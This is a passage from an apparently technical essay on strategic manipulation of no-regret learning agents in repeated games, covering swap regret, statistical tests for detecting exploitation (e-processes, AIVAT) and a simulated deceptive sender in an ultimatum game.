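The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. It gets 0 by committing to Top, because the learner then plays Left. To earn 2, it needs to play Bottom against Right, but Right is a best response only if the optimizer plays Bottom at most half the time. If it plays Bottom more often, the learner does better with Mid. At exactly half, the optimizer averages 0 against Right.

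Suppose the game lasts 10,000 rounds and the learner always picks the action with the highest total. The optimizer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Totals at the end for Left, Mid, Right | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Top | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 5,001 to 5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 | −500 |
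| 5,501 to 10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 | 0 |

When the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left is still 500 ahead, so the learner keeps playing it for another 500 rounds. It then moves to Right, although Mid would earn 1 in every remaining round, because Mid's total is still thousands of units behind from the first half and only catches up in the last round. The optimizer averages 0.9 a round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 0.

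The learner ends with 0 and has no external regret. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 4,500.

Hedge changes its probabilities gradually, so the plan works slightly less well against it. With Hedge's learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, the optimizer earns about 7,850. The learner's external regret is about 28, within the earlier bound of 148.

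The same schedule works against any mean-based rule in a long enough game, so a learner gains little by keeping its exact rule secret.

### Why it takes three actions

If the learner has only two actions, no optimizer can do this to a no-regret rule in any game. Suppose a learner in matching pennies considers, in hindsight, replacing every heads with tails and leaving its tails alone. It would then have played tails in every round, and external regret already covers that comparison. With three actions, a learner can replace Right with Mid and leave Left alone. The resulting sequence can contain both Left and Mid, so external regret, which only compares against playing a single action throughout, doesn't cover it.

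Deng and colleagues also prove that in zero-sum games the optimizer can't beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round, however many actions there are. An agent that uses Hedge is therefore most at risk in general-sum games where it has at least three options, such as when it sets a price or chooses a bid.

### Swap regret

Swap regret is the most the learner could have gained by replacing every use of each action with one alternative chosen for that action. In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have gained 4,500, and no replacement for Left would have gained anything. The learner's swap regret is therefore 4,500, even though its external regret is 0.

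If a learner's swap regret per round shrinks towards zero, the optimizer's average payoff can't stay above its Stackelberg value. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimizer's moves add up to some mix of Top and Bottom. If swap regret is low, Right must be close to a best response to that mix, since otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by switching those rounds to another move. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn from any mix together with a best response to it, so the optimizer averages at most about that value over those rounds. The same is true of the rounds with Left and the rounds with Mid, and so of the whole game.

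In the example, Right is a best response only if the optimizer played Top in at least half of the rounds where the learner chose Right, in which case the optimizer averages at most 0 in those rounds. Each unit the optimizer earns above that adds at least half a unit to the learner's swap regret, which matches the totals of 9,000 and 4,500. The optimizer's plan depends on making Mid look bad while the learner plays Left, then profiting while the learner plays Right. A learner with low swap regret instead judges Right by the rounds in which it played Right.

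Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) proved in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that low swap regret is also necessary. If a learning rule has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, they can construct a game in which an optimizer earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value over the whole game.

Researchers call a learning rule non-manipulable if, in the long run, the optimizer gains nothing by varying its strategy over time instead of repeating one mix. Choosing by a fair coin flip is non-manipulable because it ignores the past, but it isn't a no-regret rule. In ordinary two-player games, a no-regret rule is non-manipulable exactly when its swap regret vanishes. A no-regret rule whose swap regret doesn't vanish may still be safe in a particular game, since the construction by Mansour and colleagues can need far more optimizer actions than that game has.

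### Turning Hedge into a safer rule

A standard method, which Hartline describes, builds a low-swap-regret rule out of several copies of Hedge, one for each action:

1. Each copy recommends probabilities for all the actions.
2. The learner finds a set of probabilities that stays the same when it picks a copy with those probabilities and then follows that copy's recommendation.
3. The learner draws its action from these probabilities and sees what every action would have earned.
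4. It gives each copy those payoffs, multiplied by the probability it had assigned to that copy's action.

Suppose there are only two actions, Left and Right. The copy for Left recommends Left 80% of the time, and the copy for Right recommends Left 40% of the time. The learner should then play Left with probability 2/3, because 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3.

Step 4 protects the learner. During the first half of the optimizer's plan, the learner rarely plays Right, so the copy for Right receives only a small share of the payoffs that make Mid look bad. When the learner later turns to Right, Mid has a much smaller deficit to make up in that copy, so the copy soon recommends Mid and the optimizer then loses 2 a round.

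The guarantee takes longer to become useful than the one for external regret. Hartline bounds swap regret by 2h√(k ln k / n) per round, where h is the range of payoffs, k the number of actions and n the number of rounds. The corresponding bound for external regret is smaller by a factor of √k. In the three-action game, swap regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 726, so the optimizer can earn at most about 1,450, which is much less than 9,000 but still well above 0.

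In a game with this range of payoffs, the learner needs about 530,000 rounds to bring the bound down to 0.01 a round with three actions, and 74 million with a hundred. For external regret, it needs about 176,000 rounds with three actions and 740,000 with a hundred. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner may do better in practice, but an agent that expects to play a few thousand rounds with many actions can't rely on them.

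### Private information and several moves

In a Bayesian game, the learner knows something that the optimizer doesn't, such as its own cards or how much it values an item for sale. In an extensive-form game, such as poker or bargaining, players move several times in sequence. Swap regret has no obvious definition in either kind of game.

Suppose a poker player bets half the time, whether its hand is strong or weak. It might be switching between "always bet" and "never bet", or between "bet only when strong" and "bet only when weak". Both produce the same betting frequencies, but their swap regret can differ because it depends on how much the player would gain by replacing one complete plan with another.

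Running a separate low-swap-regret rule for each type of hand does not always protect the learner. Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which the optimizer still gains a fixed amount per round. They found a stronger condition that does protect the learner, but their method has to track every complete plan. With ten types of hand and ten actions for each, there are 10^10 plans.

*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) solves much of this problem. It defines "profile swap regret", which depends only on the average joint play of both sides. This is the learner's lowest possible regret across all the ways to break that average down into pairs of strategies, one for each side. Keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient for a rule to be non-manipulable in these games. The paper also gives an efficient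 method that limits the optimizer's total gain over its Stackelberg value to an amount that grows with √(dT), where d measures the size of the game.

The method keeps profile swap regret low, but calculating that regret from a record of play is computationally hard, so an owner may be unable to check from the logs how well the rule has done. The method also requires the learner to see the optimizer's moves. A learner that sees only the payoff each of its own options would have given has to meet a stronger condition.

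### Several learners at once

A rule that protects one learner may fail when several learners face the same optimizer. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two learners who both use the copies method. In each round, all three players choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the optimizer, and the optimizer earns 1 if the learners choose differently.

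The learners see the same history, so both play 1 with the same probability p, but they draw their choices independently. Their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. The optimizer therefore benefits from keeping p near one half.

If the optimizer tosses a fair coin every round, it will sometimes have played more 1s than 0s, or the reverse. Both learners then lean the same way and agree more often. If the optimizer instead alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., the counts never differ by more than one, and p stays very close to one half. The optimizer then earns almost exactly 0.5 a round, which is more than any fixed mix can earn. Collina and colleagues prove a gap of only about 0.00001 a round, but for a fair coin and a long game the gap is roughly 0.014.

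The manipulation barely hurts the learners in this game, since each still matches the optimizer about half the time. It could hurt them more in other games. Agents that run the same software are natural targets for this manipulation because they tend to favor the same action at the same time.

Learners that can share secret random bits can coordinate as if they were one player, which restores the two-player protection. A single owner could arrange this for its own agents, but competing sellers on a marketplace probably couldn't. For learners without shared randomness, Collina and colleagues give a joint procedure that protects the whole group. Each learner can also check whether the others are following it, and switch to an ordinary low-swap-regret rule if they aren't. But the procedure must compute a Nash equilibrium every round, and they show that any efficient substitute would also give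 an efficient way to find approximate Nash equilibria, which researchers doubt exists.

Having several learners can also hurt the optimizer. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) describes a game in which two learners earn 1 each by coordinating on either of two outcomes. The optimizer earns 1 from the first outcome and nothing from the second, and the learners can settle on the second permanently without regret.

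### How hard it is to find the best plan

The two-stage plan in the three-action game is easy to find. In general, the optimizer has to steer a set of running totals, one for each of the learner's actions, along the most profitable path. Deng and colleagues described this problem in 2019 but couldn't say how to solve it.

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first sign that planning around a learner might be hard. It showed that when the learner always follows the leader, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best plan in every game. This assumes that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. But the proof relied on the difference between earning T and earning T − 1, so an efficient optimizer could still have come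 within one unit of the best plan.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closed most of that gap. It shows that, under the same assumption, no efficient optimizer can always come within a certain fixed per-round amount of the best plan. The result covers a wide range of mean-based rules, including Hedge, and holds even if the optimizer can use mixed strategies.

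The proof uses a game built on a network of points, some of them linked. The optimizer first raises the learner's total for an action that belongs to one point, then collects a reward while the learner plays that action. If it does this for two linked points, an "alarm" action overtakes the rewarding ones in the learner's totals and the rewards stop. To earn a lot, the optimizer needs a large set of points with no links between them, which is famously hard to find.

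This gives a learner very little protection. The proof concerns specially constructed games that get bigger as they get longer, and an optimizer doesn't need the best plan to harm the learner. It can efficiently compute a good Stackelberg strategy, as Assos and colleagues note, and it gains more from any steering that improves on that strategy.

Small games can be easy to solve completely. In *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Guo and Mu (2023) worked out the best plan against Hedge in zero-sum games where each player has two actions. The plan repeats a fixed cycle except for a short stretch at the end. In matching pennies, an optimizer that alternates heads and tails wins about 59 units from Hedge over 10,000 rounds, half the 118 that the regret bound allows. More generally, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that in zero-sum games, an optimizer that best-responds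 to the learner's current probabilities falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret bound.

The hardness may even be a problem for the learner's owner, who can't efficiently calculate how much a clever optimizer could gain from a mean-based rule. An audit gives only a lower bound on that gain, while a low-swap-regret rule has a proven upper bound.

### What this is worth when deciding whether to leave

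Low swap regret limits what the optimizer earns, but it still guarantees the learner only its security value. In the three-action game, the optimizer gets 0 whether it always plays Top or mixes Top and Bottom equally, while the learner earns 0.1 a round against Top and 0 against the mix. If the learner's outside option is worth 0.05, it should stay when the optimizer always plays Top and leave when the optimizer mixes.

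In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 1 a round, because defecting is the learner's best response to any commitment. A low-swap-regret learner also gets about 1 a round, so it should leave if leaving is worth 2 a round, even though nobody has manipulated it.

Stackelberg terms can also suit both sides. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the optimizer's first:

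| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The optimizer plays Down just over half the time, which makes Right the learner's best response. The optimizer then earns almost 2.5 a round, and the learner earns slightly more than 0.5. If both would get 0 by not playing, both should play. But if the learner can get 0.7 elsewhere, it should leave. If the optimizer couldn't commit, it would play Up, which always pays it 1 more than Down. Both players would then earn 1, so the learner would stay.

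The choice of learning rule can decide whether a game is worth playing. Suppose a seller offers an item to the same buyer every round, and the item is worth a new random amount between 0 and 1 to the buyer each time. In a single sale, the seller's best price is 0.5, which earns the seller 0.25 on average and gives the buyer 0.125. Assos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a seller can take nearly everything from a buyer that uses EXP3, which here means close to 0.5 a round. According to Deng and colleagues, the same work found no-regret rules that limit the seller to what it could earn in a single sale. A buyer that could get 0.1 a round elsewhere should stay if it has such a rule and enough rounds for the guarantee to take effect, and leave if it only has EXP3.

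A learner that knows something about the optimizer's payoffs may be able to do better than Stackelberg terms. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, consider a learner that reveals its whole learning rule in advance to an optimizer, which then plays its best response. They point out that in some games Hedge is not the best rule to commit to, whatever the learner believes about the optimizer's payoffs. Under the best no-regret rule, the learner in effect offers the optimizer an outcome and switches to a low-swap-regret rule if the optimizer departs from that outcome.

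In the three-action game, the learner could offer a five-round cycle: two rounds of Top and Left, one of Bottom and Mid, and two of Bottom and Right. The optimizer would average 0.4 a round and the learner 0.24, so both would do better than under a low-swap-regret rule. The learner would still have no external regret, but would knowingly accept some swap regret in the rounds where it plays Right.

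In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only a learner willing to accept external regret can offer to keep cooperating. An optimizer that cares about its long-run earnings should accept the offer, because it earns 3 a round from mutual cooperation instead of 1 from mutual defection. If the learner can get 2 a round by leaving, it should try this offer first.

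## Test whether losses are bad luck or exploitation

An agent that has lost 20 units over 200 rounds of matching pennies may be facing a predictor that is right 55% of the time, or it may just be unlucky. If it played by flipping a fair coin, it would lose at least that much about 9% of the time. The agent can use a statistical test to decide between the two explanations. The null hypothesis, which it should reject only on strong evidence, is that its average payoff is at least what its strategy should earn. For a fair coin with no fee, that is 0 units per round.

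The test can raise a false alarm or miss real exploitation. The agent can make both errors rare only by playing enough rounds, and a strong predictor takes money from it during those rounds.

### How many rounds a test needs

Let μ be the agent's average loss per round relative to the benchmark, and σ the standard deviation of a single round's result. Over n rounds, luck typically moves the average by σ/√n, known as the standard error. To keep false alarms at 5%, the agent raises the alarm only if its average is at least 1.645 standard errors below the benchmark. To catch a real loss 80% of the time, it needs the expected shortfall to be another 0.842 standard errors beyond that line. So μ has to be about 2.49σ/√n, which gives

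n ≈ (2.49σ/μ)².

In matching pennies at stakes of 1, σ is close to 1.

| Predictor's accuracy | Loss per round | Rounds needed | Expected loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 39 | 15 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 155 | 31 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 620 | 62 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 15,500 | 309 |

A test that finds nothing early on is weak evidence against exploitation. After 100 rounds against the 55% predictor, the agent has only a 26% chance of noticing that it is being exploited. The same formula shows why 100 hands against elite players provided so little evidence about Solly, the Liar's Poker program. Its trained opponent won 0.12 units a hand, and the owner would have needed about 430 hands to detect a loss of that size.

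Poker takes far longer because its results vary so much. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016), a no-limit hold'em program played a million games against itself with stacks of 100 big blinds. The standard deviation was about 13 big blinds a game (25.96 chips, with a big blind of 2 chips). *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that professional players consider 0.05 big blinds a game (50 mbb/g) a sizable margin. An agent needs about 417,000 games to detect a loss of that size. In the DeepStack matches, which used stacks of 200 big blinds, the standard deviation was up to about 26 big blinds, so an agent playing with stacks that size could need four times as many games.

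For example, in 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost more than 90 mbb/g. Burch and colleagues describe that result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

### Small losses cost more before they show

By the time the test is likely to detect the loss, the agent has lost about nμ, or 6.2σ²/μ. This total is inversely proportional to μ, so an opponent that wins half as much per round wins twice as much before the agent notices. The 51% predictor wins about 309 units before detection, five times as much as the 55% predictor. The poker opponent with an edge of 50 mbb/g wins about 20,900 big blinds. An agent that can't afford to lose that much needs a limit on its losses as well as a test.

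An opponent that knows how long the game will last can keep its edge small enough that a test will probably miss it. If the agent plans to run one test after 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, a predictor that limits its edge to 0.0125 units a round wins 125 units on average and has only about a 35% chance of being detected.

Some losses are too small to detect in a lifetime. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) used this as the standard for calling the two-player game with fixed bet sizes "essentially" solved. The standard assumes a player who always uses the best possible counter-strategy and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million games. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds a game, 1.64 standard errors is 1.64 × 5/√61,320,000, or about 0.00105 big blinds per game. Bowling and colleagues therefore set the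 threshold at one thousandth of a big blind per game (1 mbb/g), and their strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/g.

A loss below this threshold can still be large in total. At 0.986 mbb/g, the strategy would lose about 60,000 big blinds over the 70 years. The standard is also generous to the strategy, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a loss exactly at the threshold only half the time. The imaginary player would need about 180 years of play to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.986 mbb/g.

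### Why the agent can't just keep checking

The sample-size formula assumes that the agent picks n in advance and tests once. An agent that is losing money will want to test sooner, and to test again if the first result is unclear. Each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. If the agent tests its running total at ten evenly spaced points, at the 5% level each time, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 17%. If it tests after every round and never stops playing, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) notes that ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees whenever the data influence the decision to stop.

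One repair is to treat the test as a bet. The agent starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and, before each round of matching pennies, stakes 10% of it at even odds on losing that round. A lost round multiplies the capital by 1.1 and a won round multiplies it by 0.9. If the predictor has no edge, the bet is fair and the capital doesn't grow on average. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check the capital after every round and raise the alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole game.

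Statisticians call this kind of running score an e-process. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines it as a sequence of non-negative scores whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule decides when to stop. Multiplying the results of successive bets gives an e-process as long as each bet is fair given everything that happened before it. The guarantee therefore holds even if the opponent adapts to the whole history of the game.

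The agent must place each bet before it sees the result. Suppose it loses ten rounds in a row, then decides that it should have bet 40% of its capital on losing each one. Those bets would have multiplied its capital by 29, but it can't count them because it chose them afterwards.

Against a predictor that is right 55% of the time, the capital's natural logarithm grows on average by

0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.005

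a round. Statisticians give this figure in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the capital reaches the threshold after about 600 rounds on average. For example, 330 losses and 270 wins bring it to 20.2. No other fixed stake grows faster here. The best stake equals the agent's expected loss per unit bet, which is 0.1. Against a 51% predictor, the best stake is 2% and the wait is about 15,000 rounds.

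These averages are close to the fixed test's 620 and 15,500 rounds, but the number of rounds the betting test needs varies more. By my calculation of the same random walk, it needs roughly 870 rounds to detect the 55% predictor 80% of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) says that e-processes often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is fixed, and proposes tracking whether the planned final test will reject. An agent that knows it must play exactly 620 rounds should use the fixed test. The betting test is more useful to an agent that can leave at any time.

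### Choosing the stake

The agent can't know the best stake without knowing how accurate the predictor is. Staking too much is worse than staking too little. Against a 51% predictor, a 10% stake shrinks the capital by about 0.3% a round, so the agent will probably never notice its losses. Against a 55% predictor, a 2% stake still works, but it takes about 1,660 rounds instead of the 600 needed with a 10% stake.

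The agent can divide its starting capital equally among stakes of 2%, 10% and 40%, and the total is still an e-process. In the worst case, one of the three shares has to grow 60-fold by itself, which takes about 820 rounds against the 55% predictor and 20,500 against the 51% one. This is about a third longer than if the agent had known the best stake, which seems reasonable.

It can also learn the stake as it goes. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method for a different purpose. Players in its repeated games agree on a mixed strategy for each player, but they see only one another's actual moves. They cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is following the agreement, then punish forever. The paper compares this to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood markers over time and impose sanctions once the record becomes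 too unlikely for a clean athlete.

After each move, the test multiplies the player's score by the move's estimated probability divided by its agreed probability. The estimate is based on the player's earlier moves, plus one imaginary observation of each possible action. Suppose a player agreed to show heads half the time and has shown it in 12 of 18 rounds. The estimate for heads is 13/20 = 0.65, so another heads multiplies the score by 0.65/0.5 = 1.3, and tails multiplies it by 0.7. With N players and an overall false-alarm rate of γ, the test raises an alarm when any player's score reaches N/γ, which is 40 for two players and a 5% rate.

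An agent in matching pennies should apply this test to its record of wins and losses, not to the predictor's coin. If the agent shows heads about half the time, a predictor that guesses correctly 60% of the time also shows heads about half the time, so its coin looks fair. With a threshold of 20, the test would take roughly 1,200 rounds to detect a predictor that is right 55% of the time, about twice as long as with the ideal stake.

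The guarantee in *Test-then-Punish* is also much weaker than this estimate suggests. Capitaine and colleagues prove that detection takes on average at most 10 ln(1/γ)/ε² rounds plus a term that grows with 1/ε⁵, where ε measures how far the player has moved from the agreed mix. For a player that shows heads 55% of the time, ε is 0.05 and the first term alone is about 12,000 rounds. The proof assumes that everyone sees all the moves and that a cheating player switches to one other mix and keeps to it, which a predictor that reacts to the agent does not do.

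### Opponents that change their play

An opponent can make exploitation harder to detect by limiting it to a few rounds. Suppose a predictor guesses correctly 60% of the time in 100 of every 1,000 rounds and plays at random in the rest. If the agent knew which rounds to examine, it would need about 155 of them to distinguish exploitation from bad luck, and would lose 31 units. If it doesn't know, it has to test all rounds together, where the average loss is only 0.02 units per round, so it needs about 15,500 rounds and loses 309 units.

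Much of the work on testing opponents assumes that they don't change strategy during the test. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025), players check their beliefs about each other at the end of each epoch, a long block of rounds in which nobody changes strategy. By the paper's formula, telling a 55% coin from a fair one takes about 2,950 rounds if false alarms and missed detections must each stay below 5% and there is almost no tolerance for small differences. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) extends the approach to games whose state changes and to players who see only noisy signals of each other's moves. Players still keep their strategies fixed within each epoch, which an opponent trying to avoid detection has no reason to do.

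A more deliberate opponent can lose on purpose at first. Suppose a predictor that could be right 55% of the time starts by showing the opposite of what it predicts, so that it wins only 45% of the first 300 rounds. It loses 30 units, and the agent's betting capital, at a 10% stake, shrinks to about 0.011. Once the predictor starts playing to win, the capital takes about 1,500 rounds to reach 20, instead of 600. The predictor wins 150 units in those rounds and ends up 120 ahead, compared with 60 if it had played to win from the start.

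Capitaine and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own continuous test, where a favourable history can delay detection. Their other version judges each batch of rounds separately, so early good behaviour doesn't carry over. It also covers any kind of deviation, including one that reacts to earlier moves, because it limits how much a player can gain in a batch without setting off the alarm. For two players with two actions each, their formula keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5% per batch if a batch has about 254 rounds and the alarm sounds when a player's frequency is off by 10 percentage points. But with a 5% risk in each batch, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten batches.

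The agent can keep the overall guarantee by starting new bets at set times. It could divide its capital into ten equal parts and start betting with a new part every 300 rounds. The opponent's early losses then reduce only the first part. Against the predictor that loses on purpose, the agent would typically raise the alarm about 1,000 rounds after the real attack began, which cuts the predictor's overall gain from 120 to about 70. However, the agent takes about 1,000 rounds instead of 600 to catch a predictor that plays to win from the start.

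### Removing luck from the results

An agent can also decide sooner by reducing σ. Halving σ cuts both the number of rounds needed and the loss before detection to a quarter. In poker, most of the variation comes from the cards and the players' random choices, and the agent can estimate how much these helped or hurt it.

Burch and colleagues' method, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), does this with a value function, a fixed rule that estimates what each position is worth to the agent. For each random event, AIVAT takes the average value of the possible outcomes, subtracts the value of the actual outcome, and adds the difference to the agent's result. Suppose the agent's starting cards are worth 2 big blinds more than average, and it wins 1.5 big blinds. The correction is −2, so the adjusted result is −0.5 big blinds.

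AIVAT corrects for the agent's own random choices in the same way. Suppose the agent bluffs 30% of the time in some position and folds otherwise, and the value function assigns −1 to bluffing and 0 to folding. The average is −0.3, so when the agent bluffs, the correction is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play them the same way. This works because the opponent couldn't see those cards, so it would have made the same moves.

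Each correction averages to zero even if the value function is bad, so AIVAT gives the right answer on average. A better value function only makes the results less noisy. Burch and colleagues measured how much the method helps when one player's strategy is known.

| Match | Standard deviation, chips | With AIVAT | Games needed fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-limit hold'em, program against itself | 25.96 | 8.10 | 10 |
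| No-limit hold'em, against a stronger program | 26.31 | 8.30 | 10 |
| Leduc hold'em, equilibrium strategy against itself | 3.51 | 0.006 | 300,000 |
| Leduc hold'em, against random calls and raises | 5.76 | 1.44 | 16 |

The third row is an ideal case because the value function came from the same strategy that both sides were playing. In the last row, the value function fits the opponent badly and the saving is much smaller. An agent facing an unfamiliar predictor should expect a saving closer to that in the last row.

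For the poker opponent with an edge of 50 mbb/g, the no-limit saving cuts the wait from about 417,000 games to 40,500, and the loss during it from 20,900 big blinds to about 2,000. With DeepStack's better value function, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by 85%, so each game gave as much information as about 44 games without AIVAT. That made it possible to judge single matches of 3,000 games, where luck could easily shift the raw result by several hundred mbb/g. Of the 11 professionals who finished such a match, 10 lost by a statistically significant margin. The other lost an estimated 70 mbb/g, which could still have been luck.

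### What the correction needs

Much of the reduction in variance depends on knowing the probability of every action the agent might have taken. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 70 mbb/g over 10,000 hands against professionals, with a standard error of 88. Its developers knew its probabilities, so they could use AIVAT, and they estimated its true win rate at 48 mbb/g, with a standard error of 25. Kim and Sandholm (2026) analysed the same hands without those probabilities in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. They could correct only for luck in the cards, and an established method for doing so left the standard error at 85. An agent that randomizes should therefore record its probabilities at every decision, as well as the action it took.

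Kim and Sandholm reduced the standard error further by giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were uncertain. They report that this cuts the number of hands needed by 43%, but that figure is relative to their own unweighted version, which was noisier than plain chip counts. Compared with chip counts, the reduction is about 27%. The weighting can also bias the result, though they estimated the bias at only 3 mbb/g here.

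Their more important finding is that an analyst can get any answer by choosing the value function after seeing the results. One value function made all 14 players, including Pluribus, appear to be winning more than 2,000 mbb/g from each other, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. By tuning other value functions, Kim and Sandholm "proved" with overwhelming statistical significance both that each player had won and that the same player had lost. An agent therefore has to choose its value function before the match, just as it has to place its bets before each round. It also shouldn't accept one from the opponent or anyone else with an interest in the outcome.

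Hidden cards cause a different problem. When a poker hand ends with a fold, the agent usually doesn't learn what the opponent held. AIVAT needs those cards for its averages, and Kim and Sandholm note that averaging over other possible hands can become biased when some of the information is missing. Someone with complete records, such as the match organizer, can still run the full calculation. The agent can safely correct for its own starting cards, because the deal is random whatever the opponent does. It has to be more careful with later shared cards, because the opponent's bets reveal something about which cards it holds and therefore which remain in the deck.

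Computer poker competitions use a simpler method, which Li and colleagues describe. Two programs play a set of hands, then swap seats and play the same cards again, so neither is luckier in the cards it is dealt. This is useful for an owner who can run the agent twice without letting it remember the first set, but most opponents won't agree to replay a match.

### Testing against the right benchmark

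Even a careful test can find exploitation where there is none if it uses the wrong benchmark. Bowling and colleagues calculated that the dealer's advantage in limit hold'em is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g. In an ordinary match, the players take turns as dealer, so the advantage cancels out. But an agent that never deals and tests its results against zero would probably conclude within about 20,000 games that it was being exploited, even if both sides played perfectly. Similarly, an agent that pays 0.05 a round to play matching pennies should test its results against −0.05.

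A learning agent has to allow for losses while it learns. Over 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, Hedge can lose up to 118 units on average, and bad luck could easily add another 164. The agent should conclude that something is wrong with its program or its source of random numbers only if it has lost more than about 282 units.

The benchmark also determines what an alarm means. A test against the value of the game checks for any exploitation. If an audit has found that the agent's strategy can lose up to e per round, the agent can test against the value minus e, and an alarm then suggests that the opponent has found a weakness the audit missed. If the agent was tossing a supposedly fair coin, an alarm suggests a fault in the coin.

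*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses another benchmark. Its e-process, like external regret, compares the agent's play with other actions, and grows when a different action would have done better. An agent that tosses a fair coin against an opponent that always shows heads would quickly trigger this test, although it has lost nothing.

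## Notice an opponent whose reasoning you cannot reproduce

In bargaining, an agent's security value, the payoff it can guarantee itself, is a poor benchmark for testing its results. A bargainer that can refuse every deal is guaranteed its outside option and often nothing more, so an opponent can take nearly all the gains from trade without pushing the bargainer below that level. The agent can instead compare its results with what it expected from this opponent. But that expectation comes from the agent's own model, and an opponent that understands the model can imitate a type of opponent the agent thinks it recognizes.

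### Depth of mentalising

Depth of mentalising is the number of layers in an agent's reasoning about other minds. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) numbers the levels from −1. An agent at level −1 reacts to events without modelling its opponent. At every higher level k, an agent models its opponent as level k − 1. For example, a level 1 agent models its opponent as level 0, so it can work out what that opponent will conclude from each move the level 1 agent makes.

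An agent cannot represent an opponent that models it from a higher level of reasoning. Its model of the opponent would have to contain an exact copy of the agent, including the agent's model of the opponent, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. Adding a layer to the agent's reasoning doesn't help, because the opponent can add one too.

An agent that plays its secure strategy can ignore how deeply its opponent reasons. That depth matters when the agent tries to get more than its security value and has to predict the opponent to do so.

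### A sender that poses as random

Alon and colleagues simulate a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit as proposed. If it refuses, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is at level 0 and knows three types of sender. A random sender picks each of the 11 possible offers with equal probability. The other two are threshold senders, which want to keep more than 0.1 and more than 0.5 respectively. They usually open with an offer close to 0, raise it if the receiver refuses, and stick with whatever the receiver accepts. The receiver should therefore refuse low offers from a threshold sender. A random sender doesn't respond to refusals, so the receiver should accept anything it offers.

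A level 1 sender takes advantage of this by posing as random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, 0.5, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make. Suppose the receiver starts by giving each of the three types a one-third chance, and each of the two threshold senders would open with 0.5 only 0.4% of the time. A random sender does so about 9% of the time (one in 11), so after this offer the receiver thinks there is a 92% chance that the sender is random.

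The sender then cuts its offers sharply. This should make the receiver suspicious, but it doesn't weaken the receiver's belief that the sender is random. A random sender is as likely to make twelve offers of 0.1 as any other particular sequence, and a threshold sender wouldn't cut an offer that the receiver had just accepted.

On average, the sender keeps 40% more than the receiver expects if the sender's threshold is 0.1, and 70% more if it is 0.5. The receiver never changes its behaviour. If it expects an even split on average, as it would from a random sender, it gets about 0.30 or 0.15 a round, respectively, instead of 0.50.

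Bayesian updating fails here because it only compares the types on the receiver's list with one another, without testing whether any of them fits. A list that includes a "behaves at random" type is especially easy to exploit, because the receiver can attribute any behavior that doesn't fit the other types to that one.

### Testing whether any known opponent fits

Alon and colleagues add a check that they call the ℵ-mechanism, after the Hebrew letter aleph. The receiver doesn't have to understand the sender's plan. It only has to notice that no type on its list would produce these results. After each round, it goes through the list as follows:

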